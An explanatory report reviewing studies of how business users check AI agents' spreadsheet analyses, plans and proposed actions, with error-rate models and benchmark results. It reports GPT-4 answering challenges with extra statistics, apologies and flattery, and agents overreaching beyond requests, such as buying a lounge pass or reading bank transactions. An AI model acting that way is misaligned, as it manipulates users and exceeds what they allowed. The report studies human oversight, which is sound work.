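Rows can also disappear when data is loaded into a spreadsheet. In 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of England's daily figures for 25 September to 2 October. Laboratories had sent their results as text files, which the agency loaded into an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows per sheet. Each case took up several rows, so a sheet could be full after about 1,400 cases, and the process left out the rest. The people tested had received their results, but contact tracers got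 the missing cases late.

Someone could have checked every formula and record in those workbooks and found no errors. But the workbooks contained fewer cases than the laboratories' files, so comparing the two counts would have revealed the problem. The same kind of comparison would reveal a join that drops customers or a range that stops at row 480, before the data ends.

It helps less with the duplicate deletion, because a deletion is supposed to reduce the number of rows. Suppose the deletion matches on customer name alone and removes 140 of the manager's 511 sales, all of them genuine. At $1,000 each, recorded sales fall from $511,000 to $371,000, and the 5% commission falls from $25,550 to $18,550. That $7,000 error is more than four times the $1,600 error that the formula's wrong range would cause.

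The result would also look better than the original, because each name would appear only once. If the manager searched for duplicate names, she would find none. To see the mistake, she would have to look at the deleted rows, where different dates, amounts or invoice numbers would show that the sales were separate. If the agent kept only each customer's most recent sale, records of older debts would be gone too, and the reminder rule would never send reminders for them. Even if she then corrected the range in the commission formula, she would still get $18,550.

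## How well business users judge a finished AI analysis

An office worker who asks an AI agent to analyse her data often gets back a short written account of the method and result, with the code hidden. She has to judge whether the method answers her question, because she can't check the account for errors such as a wrong cell reference. In the spreadsheet experiments, people found planning errors harder to spot than entry errors. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well marketing and sales professionals judge such analyses.

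### Reading an analysis without its code

Virk and Liu ran two online surveys, with 10 and 18 participants from the United States and Britain. All of them worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had ever worked as a programmer or data scientist. Of the 26 who said how often they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data, 18 did so daily or weekly.

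In the first survey, each participant read eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a hypothetical TV company. The analyses answered questions a manager might ask, such as why sales peaked on certain dates. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code for each question, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations where necessary, so participants who missed a flaw hadn't been misled by a false description of the code.

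The conditions favoured careful reading. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, then list its shortcomings, including missing steps. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Even so, participants caught none of the flaws consistently, and many were found by only one person. All ten people missed some that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they could lead directly to a poor business decision. Because everyone saw the warning, the survey can't establish whether it helped, but it evidently didn't solve the problem. The warning in Panko's experiment likewise changed people's confidence more clearly than their results.

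The ten participants identified 79 flaws in total, or about one per person per task. According to Virk and Liu, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved knowledge of marketing and 40.7% needed neither, with some flaws in more than one category. These percentages fit a total of 54 better than 79, so Virk and Liu may have counted each distinct flaw once.

These results don't give a detection rate comparable to those from the experiments with planted errors, because Virk and Liu's list of flaws grew as participants added their own, and some entries are debatable. One task asked the AI to maximise sales by adjusting factors such as advertising "within reasonable ranges". The AI kept each factor within its historical range, and Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because a company can spend more on advertising than it ever has. All ten participants missed it, but some may have read that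 step and agreed with it, since the historical range is a fair interpretation of "reasonable" and predictions tend to be less dependable outside the data they are based on.

### Missing steps and unused business knowledge

The results for four of the flaws show a rough pattern:

| Flaw in the AI's analysis | Who noticed |
|---|---|
| Tested one price when the question gave a range | 5 of 10 |
| Ignored seasons and holidays when explaining peaks in sales | A minority |
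| Left out variables that would have helped to predict sales | Nobody |
| Never considered going beyond historical levels of advertising | Nobody |

Participants flagged mistakes stated in the explanation, such as faulty logic, more often than omissions. Virk and Liu don't give separate rates for the two, but the pattern matches the older research, in which omissions were among the hardest errors to find. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in education. Experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 51% of planted false positives (the AI reports something that isn't there) and 40% of planted false negatives (it fails to report something that is). They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

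Many of the flaws could be spotted without knowing statistics. People in marketing know that holidays affect sales, yet most participants didn't apply this to the analysis of sales peaks. Another analysis "optimised" how much the company's competitors advertised online, which the company doesn't control. Virk and Liu conclude that participants had difficulty applying their own knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting.

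The examples make this fairly convincing. One analysis compared two ways of predicting sales and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. A marketing associate thought that "pitting two models against each other" was a productive idea and saw no obvious deficiency. But the error is in squared units, so a manager can learn almost nothing from it. A manager could at least compare its square root, about 11,600, with a week's sales. A chief marketing officer came closer to identifying the problem, complaining that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

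The price range was easier to check because a reader could compare the question with the method on the screen. The question was how much sales would increase with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and according to the explanation, the AI had tested $1,000. Holidays did not appear on the screen, so a reader had to think of them unprompted, as with the due date in the sales manager's reminder rule.

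### Clearer steps and suggested alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people missed the AI's decisions because the decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs, or because people couldn't imagine a different choice. For the second survey, they generated new analyses and divided each explanation into separate steps with headings. Each of the 18 participants read four analyses in this form and four that also described two alternatives for every step, such as a different measure of error. Nine people read each analysis in each form.

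The clearest effect was on the pricing flaw:

| Form of explanation | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps plus alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the improvement from 5 of 10 to 8 of 9 about one time in seven. The same is true of the drop to 4 of 9. This was the only flaw for which the steps alone made a substantial difference. The survey is weak evidence that a heading makes an obvious gap easier to see, though that seems plausible.

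On three tasks, people found fewer flaws when they saw alternatives than when they saw only the steps, but on four others they found by far the most flaws when they saw alternatives. The alternatives were mostly technical, and two participants complained about this. The extra flaws people found were generally unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that reading about other options may make people think harder in general, but they treat this as early evidence. Only some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

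### Little testing of an agent's formulas

Unlike Virk and Liu's participants, those in *TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) had formulas to inspect, but they seem to have made little use of them. The researchers recruited 20 regular Excel users to build spreadsheets with two AI agents. One was TableTalk, a prototype based on GPT-4o that guides the user through the work and suggests next steps, and the other was the version of Copilot in Excel then available.

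Each participant used one agent to calculate weighted student grades and the other to work out hours and client payments, including an overtime rate. The researchers made the tasks too hard to finish in the 15 minutes allowed for each, and nobody finished. Six other spreadsheet users then compared pairs of the resulting spreadsheets and preferred the one made with TableTalk in 42 of 60 comparisons.

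These evaluators also found formula errors in spreadsheets from both agents. Some Copilot spreadsheets calculated a weighted average without the weights, and some TableTalk spreadsheets had a formula with the wrong range, much like the sales manager's commission formula. The people who built the spreadsheets did very little testing or debugging, and Liang and colleagues conclude that they relied too much on the agents' formulas.

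One participant asked TableTalk to show "Excellent" for an overall grade of 100% and got this formula:

`=IF(SUM(B2:H2)=100,"Excellent",SUM(B2:H2))`

A participant using TableTalk needed a weighted average of grades, with "Excellent" shown for 95% or more. The formula showed "Excellent" only if the grades added up to exactly 100, and otherwise showed their sum. Instead of reading the formula, the participant kept describing the desired result in the chat. TableTalk changed the formula in response, but the values in the column stayed the same, so the participant didn't realise anything had changed.

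The claim that participants relied too much on the agent is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. They had limited time and couldn't finish their spreadsheets, and some may have meant to check the work at the end. They were also told to try the agent before doing anything by hand. The researchers didn't count the tests people ran or the errors in each spreadsheet, so the study gives no error detection rate.

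One reason for caution is that the evaluators' comments favored TableTalk over Copilot much more on how finished the spreadsheets looked than on whether they were right. The researchers sorted the 166 comments by topic and by whether they were positive. On polish, 86% of the comments about TableTalk's spreadsheets were positive, compared with 25% for Copilot's. On correctness, the figures were 50% and about 37%. TableTalk's users also spent nearly two minutes less per task thinking about what to do and verifying suggestions. Each percentage is based on only 19 to 28 comments, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the older finding that people trust long, well-formatted spreadsheets.

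*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of failures collected by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, argues that when people generate formulas without understanding them, spreadsheets lose the informal human judgement that often keeps them under control. It also acknowledges that a correct AI-written formula may be correct everywhere people reuse it.

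### People who can read the code

Programming knowledge helps, but less than one might hope. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

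Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). Laziness doesn't explain the rest, because people usually did something beyond the automatic checks. The 43 failures break down like this:

| How the check failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the automatic checks | 6 |
| Only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check of a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
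| Evidence of the defect on screen, but not recognised | 5 |
| Defect recognised, but not repaired | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to calculate a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The sales manager could similarly test her commission formula by changing the last sale, in row 512, and seeing whether the commission changes, but she would have to suspect the formula's range before she thought of that test.

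In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it.

Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In the later tasks they chose better checks and understood the results better, but they didn't check more often. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but every participant received it, so practice could explain some of the gain.

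### Checking one's own data

The most encouraging evidence comes from experts working with data they know. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used Claude Science, an AI agent from Anthropic, on their own data. All ten looked at tissue images to assess the agent's work, and four opened the data in an image viewer they already used. One of the four wasn't sure what the agent was doing when it removed background signal from an image. This scientist read the files and logs, opened the data in the viewer and concluded that the step had worked.

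These scientists used their knowledge of the subject to judge a technical result, which Virk and Liu's participants rarely managed. They had the source images, a familiar tool and a personal interest in the answer. However, Hugie and colleagues planted no errors, so nobody knows how many the scientists missed. Checking could also be slow. After a first failed attempt, one scientist needed 24 minutes to get a usable view of the data.

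People who check AI output can still miss errors. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, watched 12 blind people use AI tools of their choice for spreadsheet tasks. All of them verified the output and none fully trusted it, but they missed about half of the visual errors, such as missing charts or wrong colours. That share is weak evidence about sighted users, because screen readers convey charts and colours poorly. The participants' use of a second AI model is more relevant. Nine gave the output to another model, and agreement between models sometimes gave them false confidence because the models made similar mistakes.

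The same model may defend its answer when a user questions it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 typically kept its conclusion and added more supporting statistics, then apologies and flattery. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in, and newer models may respond differently. But the manager would do better to check the agent's answer against her sales records than to ask the agent whether it is sure.

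### Which flaws appear and which ones people notice

The flaws found in an AI analysis depend on both the model that makes them and the reader who has to notice them. Newer models have long since overtaken Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, so Virk and Liu's survey and the TableTalk study are poor guides to how often a current agent makes mistakes. A current agent asked about prices from $800 to $1,200 would probably test more than one price in that range. In *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, the financial modeller Ian Schnoor dates the first AI tools able to build strong financial models to February 2026. According to the same article, their work still needs close human review.

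Errors made by better models aren't necessarily easier to find. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 agents on building 101 financial workbooks from scratch, the longest of which would take an experienced person about 33 hours. The best agent passed on only 16%, but a pass also required good layout and maintainable formulas, so a failed workbook didn't necessarily contain wrong numbers. Most of the wrong numbers came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. One workbook, for example, had staff receiving their full monthly salary twice a month. These are planning errors, which checkers tend to miss.

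AI reviewers may not catch the errors that business users miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

The evidence about readers should last longer, but Virk and Liu's results need to be interpreted with care. The samples were tiny, the company was invented, and the statistical methods were beyond what the participants normally used. Unlike the study's participants, the sales manager knows her own customers and could open the workbook to look at the rows, but nobody in her office will warn her before every task or pay her a bonus for finding flaws. Their finding that people overlook what is missing seems more likely to apply to her than any of their counts, because checkers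 in several other settings have also overlooked omissions.

The reader's attention may also depend on how the agent has performed recently. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly between the visible failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it could easily be misleading. If the effect is real, the manager is least likely to notice the missing rows in her commission formula when the agent's previous work was right.

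## What happens when users approve an agent's plan or steps

Someone who reviews a finished analysis has to find an error after the agent has built the rest of its work on it. Many agents can instead pause for approval before they start or at points along the way, when a wrong assumption should be easier to spot and correct.

Approval can catch an action that nobody asked for or a requested action that the agent does wrongly, and these need different checks. If the agent proposes to e-mail the commission figures to the whole sales team when the manager only wanted them calculated, she only has to compare the action with her request to see that she should refuse. She did request all three of the actions proposed in her sales workbook, so she has to check how the agent is carrying them out. Studies of permission prompts mostly measure unrequested actions, while studies of plans and steps mostly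 measure incorrect ones, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Approving each step in a workbook

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, describe an Excel agent called Pista that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations into one step to avoid constant interruptions. At each pause, a side panel explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula, the range it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question, correct only that step or continue. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison. Before starting, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values.

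Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts tried Pista. Each did one task with Pista and another with a version of the same agent that lacked these features. That version edited the workbook directly and then summarised its changes. Each task had five parts, such as looking up prices on another sheet or removing duplicates.

| Average per person | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
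| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People described what Pista had done in considerably more detail than what the ordinary agent had done, and the difference was statistically significant. The explanation score counts the steps, formulas and cells they mentioned, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate explanation. With the ordinary agent, they talked mainly about its errors. People also found Pista's changes easier to follow and felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

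The work itself was hardly better, at 53% against 50% on a five-part task, a difference of less than a sixth of one part. The figures for issues found work out to about 34 against 28 over all 16 sessions, including issues the tool raised as well as those people noticed. The paper doesn't say how many issues there were to find, so the detection rate is unknown.

The study had so few participants, and their scores varied so widely, that it could easily have missed a true gain of 20 percentage points. It is weak evidence that step-by-step approval makes no difference, but it also doesn't show that such approval helps people get the right answer.

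### Whether taking part beats reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues go much further, arguing that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work won't be enough. Someone who reviews only the finished work has one chance to catch everything and must infer the agent's reasoning from the cell values. If she takes part throughout, she can compare each step with what she would have done and correct a mistake before other steps depend on it.

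Some participants described catching errors this way. One said the walkthrough drew attention to a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. Several said the list of decisions at the start had flagged discrepancies they would otherwise have missed.

The argument is plausible, but the results offer little support for it. If taking part had a large advantage, people should have completed clearly more of the task. The experiment also compared Pista only with an agent that gave a short summary, not with a better tool for reviewing finished work, so it can't show that such tools are insufficient.

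Fifteen of the 16 participants used Pista's branches, but only six used its display of formulas and ranges, the feature most likely to reveal a range that stops too early.

One participant trusted Pista more than the ordinary agent and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking, which is a possible drawback. Another checked the work by hand and still trusted Pista more. Sabouri and colleagues regard such trust as well founded because people formed it by watching the work, but well-founded trust should rise with accuracy, which barely improved. Only one participant described being less thorough, though the reaction resembles the way spreadsheet authors grow more confident after catching a few of their own errors.

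### Clarifying questions and plans

The plan mode that Kumar and colleagues built for Excel involves the user earlier. They tested it in February 2026 with 24 spreadsheet users. Each did one task with plan mode and a similar task with the same agent starting work immediately. Some made a personal budget and a schedule, and others chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

The planning agent asked 99 clarifying questions, and people answered 88 of them. People stated about the same number of new requirements with or without plan mode (6.5 and 6.4 per task), but earlier with it. With plan mode, 14% of their requirements came after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 41% without it.

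People were much less active once they had a plan to approve. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and two edited it directly instead of asking for changes in the chat. Six ran the plan only up to a chosen step. Yet 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and argue that it has value because people preferred working this way. It may well make an agent more pleasant to use, but the option to edit a plan doesn't correct errors unless people use it.

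People who left the plan unchanged weren't necessarily careless, since the agent had just asked them what they wanted and the plan may have suited them. The workbooks were similar in both modes. The median budget had 9 features with plan mode and 10.5 without it, and nearly everyone was satisfied either way. However, the researchers counted features such as expense categories and did not score whether the formulas were correct, so the study doesn't show whether plan mode prevented errors.

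Kumar and colleagues suggest that automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's proposals, may help explain why the workbooks were similar. The agent decided which questions mattered and proposed how to do the work, and people mostly followed.

Clarifying questions still look more promising than plans for catching planning errors and omissions, because the user has to settle a specific point. If the agent asked the sales manager what counts as a duplicate, she would probably say two rows with the same invoice number. If it asked whether to remind customers whose bills aren't due yet, she would say no.

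An agent can only ask about what it recognises as unclear, though. "Commission on all sales" is a clear request, so an agent that has misjudged where the data end has no reason to ask. When people skipped a question, the planning agent didn't ask it again. If it needed an answer, it made an assumption and put that in the plan, where the user had to notice it.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people easily miss assumptions of this kind. The researchers watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Users could edit its plan, approve actions that were hard to reverse and take over the browser at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets.

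Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay different prices. Two people noticed this, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

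The participants had three tasks running at once, which probably made them less attentive than someone watching a single task. But they said they would want to work this way, leaving the agent to run while they did something else. An office worker who does the same is likely to see the agent's work only when the agent decides to pause.

### Repairing bad plans and spoiling good ones

People edit plans when they have a reason to. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked on six everyday tasks with an agent and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. The agent's plan was flawed in three tasks and correct in the other three. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each step as the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one.

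The table gives the share of correct results in each group:

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edited plan only | Checked steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
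| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the currency plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, but a few people who could edit it repaired it and got one.

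In the alarm task, by contrast, the plan was already correct, and editing it cut the share of correct results from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't then adjust the steps. Editing also lowered the average quality of the plans for the flights, the trip and the TV repair, and improved only the currency plan.

Checking steps helped most with the trip task, where it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who checked the steps could override that choice.

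He and colleagues conclude that involving users while the agent works helps more consistently than involving them in planning. The results support this only weakly, because checking steps significantly improved the outcome only on the trip task. On four of the other five tasks, people who only checked steps did slightly worse than people who did nothing, and on the fifth they did no better. Over all six tasks, 56% of results were correct with full involvement and 54% with none, which is not a significant difference.

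People trusted flawed plans about as much as correct ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to lead to a correct result, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one. Some of this trust in flawed plans was reasonable, since the credit card plan worked 78% of the time without any help. But at least 80% trusted the currency plan, which never worked for anyone who couldn't edit it.

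He and colleagues think users trusted the plans because they looked plausible, with clearly numbered steps that covered most of the request. Similarly, in a follow-up study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who wrongly accepted an agent's answer often said its process had seemed reasonable.

Editing the plans made people less confident in them, whereas Pista's users became more trusting. But being less confident didn't help the people who edited plans tell good ones from bad ones, and they also found the work more mentally demanding.

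The currency flaw came from a rule specific to this system, which participants had learned about only in a tutorial. The sales manager might be better at spotting a mistake about her own customers. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Current agents would get far more of these tasks right, so users would have fewer bad plans to fix and would more often risk making a correct plan worse.

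### Actions that nobody asked for

The best evidence on unrequested actions comes from Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail and travel arrangements. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

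One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an AI reviewer, which let eight required actions through and referred the other ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing whether to allow, be asked about or forbid each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

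| Form of permission | People | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 34 | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| AI reviewer refers some actions to the user | 44 | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| User sets rules in advance | 35 | 97 of 245 (40%) |

After statistical adjustment, participants who approved every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than those who set rules in advance (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan later added participants to the rules group only, which weakens the randomisation, but the gap was 25 points among those recruited earlier. The difference between the rules and the AI reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

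The rules blocked less mainly because people used them to put off the decision. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the assistant asked. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. People sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the task, everyone had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, people in the rules group faced a kind of overreach they had said they would never allow but had set to "ask me first". They approved it in 24 of those cases.

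The rules group approved 67% of the prompts they saw for overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people asked to approve every action. Yan's data can't explain the gap. Anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the rules group's lower overall blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. People may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, but their ratings didn't show this, since all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

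Even the best result may look poor, since each prompt described in plain language something the user hadn't requested. The result was low partly because some of the overreach was fairly welcome. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach. They also allowed 94% of the required actions, so they were clearly telling the two apart, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

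These rates come from a short simulation in which nobody's money or data was at risk. People might be more careful with their own money at stake. More than a third of the actions were overreach, probably far more than in ordinary use. If an agent overreached very rarely, people might become so used to approving its actions that they blocked a smaller share of the overreach.

In Yan's study, the assistant never did a required action wrongly. The 60% result therefore helps predict whether the sales manager would stop the agent from e-mailing the commission figures to her team, but not whether she would notice that the formula stops at row 480.

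### Requested actions that look right

Users can catch overreach just by comparing a proposal with their request, but an incorrect version of a requested action can pass that check. In the aquarium task, nobody would have refused to let the agent calculate the saving; users needed to notice that one of the prices was a guess.

Sometimes the problem is in an earlier step and doesn't appear in the approval request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a report and, several steps later, asks to send the report to the auditor. The approval request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the user wanted to send something.

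In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some violations were visible in the proposed action itself, but most depended on earlier steps. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the forbidden actions and 92% of the legitimate ones. With a display that repeated the user's restriction and described the combined effect of the steps so far, people approved 24% of the forbidden actions and 86% of the legitimate ones. Only 20 people used each display, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the conventional prompt evidently left out information that people needed.

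The same thing could happen in the sales workbook. If the duplicate deletion has already removed genuine sales, a later prompt to calculate commission on all the remaining rows would show the right range and rate. The manager could check that prompt carefully and still approve a commission that is too low.

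## What one approval is worth, and how far the old findings apply

An approval is useful only to the extent that it removes errors. Researchers don't seem to have measured this for office workers who approve an agent's formulas, but older figures for how often people write wrong formulas and how often checkers notice them allow a rough estimate. Both rates may be different when an AI agent writes the formulas.

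### A simple model of approval

Suppose that an agent gets a share e of its formulas wrong and that the person approving them finds a share d of the wrong ones and repairs them. A formula is still wrong after approval only if the agent made an error and the approver missed it. The chance of that is e × (1 − d). Errors then add up over n formulas just as they do in an unchecked spreadsheet, so the chance R that at least one survives is

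R = 1 − (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

This calculation assumes an error rate of 2%, the low end of the range for formulas that people write, and a detection rate of 56%, the share of natural errors that Aurigemma and Panko's students found. Each approved formula then has a 0.02 × 0.44 = 0.88% chance of being wrong. The table gives the chance that at least one error survives. It also covers an agent that is ten times as accurate and an approver who finds half as many errors.

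| Share of errors the approver finds | 25 formulas, 2% wrong | 100 formulas, 2% wrong | 100 formulas, 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 87% | 18% |
| 28% | 30% | 77% | 13% |
| 56% | 20% | 59% | 8% |

A check that finds 56% of errors halves the risk that the small workbook is wrong, but cuts that risk by only about a third for the large one. At a 2% error rate, the large workbook's 100 formulas contain two errors on average, and missing either one leaves the workbook wrong.

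These figures are only illustrative. The 2% comes from formulas written by people, and the 56% comes from students checking short income forecasts. The model also uses a single detection rate for every kind of error, although people find wrong references much more often than omissions.

It also leaves out wrong repairs and false alarms. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study often noticed an error and then repaired it incorrectly. If an approver correctly repaired only three-quarters of the errors she found, the 59% in the table would rise to 69%. She could also add a new error by changing a formula that was right.

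### What the scores of current agents measure

Published test scores for spreadsheet agents don't supply a value for e, mainly because most of them count whole tasks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is one of the harder tests, with 321 business tasks based on material such as financial reports and company filings. Except on chart tasks, an agent passes only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the experts' solution, including the cells it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models in the original tests, with an overall score of 35%:

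| Type of task | Cells to change, on average | Cells it got right | Tasks entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 66 | 92% | 53% |
| Financial modelling | 1,165 | 90% | 34% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 657 | 50% | 12% |

The financial modelling results show how little a task score reveals about individual formulas. If each cell had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the agent would practically never get all 1,165 right, yet it completed 34% of the tasks perfectly. With independent errors, that success rate implies an error rate of about 0.09% per cell, more than a hundred times lower.

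Neither figure is e. The 10% includes cells that are wrong only because they draw on an earlier mistake, whereas e counts each error once, where it arises. The 0.09% is calculated as if errors were spread evenly over the workbooks, but an agent that misunderstands a workbook tends to get a lot of it wrong. A third of the workbooks had no errors, and in the others an average of about 16% of the cells that needed changing were wrong.

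Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to measuring formulas separately. Its agents build financial models that would take a human expert at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on 20 October 2026, scoring 77% overall. When it built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on whether formulas used the right inputs, but only 64% of the checks on values. A formula can refer to the right cells and still give a wrong result if one of those cells contains a wrong value.

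The formula checks therefore resemble the way spreadsheet researchers count errors, but the 11% that Claude Fable 5.1 failed is a poor estimate of e for office work. Financial experts decided what to check, and these financial models are much harder to build than a commission workbook. There is also no human score on the same checks, so the 11% can't be compared with a person's failure rate.

An agent's error rate varies with the task and with the interface it uses to control the spreadsheet. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed formulas, charts and other items from real workbooks and asked agents to recreate them. On the briefest requests, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% of tasks fully right when it controlled Excel through VBA, Excel's macro language, but only 19% through either of two other programming interfaces. Formulas were the easiest items to recreate, and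 pivot tables, which summarise data by category, were by far the hardest.

A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports on a test in which 26 models answered 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times each. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got only 54% of the questions right on all five attempts. A manager who approved a good analysis in March therefore has some reason to look carefully when the AI repeats it in April.

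Agents do much better on shorter tasks. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, is the forerunner of *SpreadsheetBench 2* and collects 912 questions that people had asked in online Excel forums. Two companies that sell spreadsheet agents report scores above 90% on it. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports 91.25% on a verified set of 400 tasks, and GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports 94.25% for the leading agent.

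Progress on the harder test has been uneven. Kimi (2026), a Chinese AI developer, reported in July that Claude Fable 5 scored 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 31.6% on *SpreadsheetBench 2*. Neither beat the older Opus 4.6's score in the original tests, although Kimi ran its tests with different software. By September, the agent in the Chinese office suite WPS had reached 50.86%, according to *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (张, 2026).

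Automation has improved faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business automation, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But office workers may have formed their opinion of agents by using weaker ones. Grumiaux's *Copilot dans Excel* (December 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had conceded that the models had not been good enough for Copilot to do complex work in Excel.

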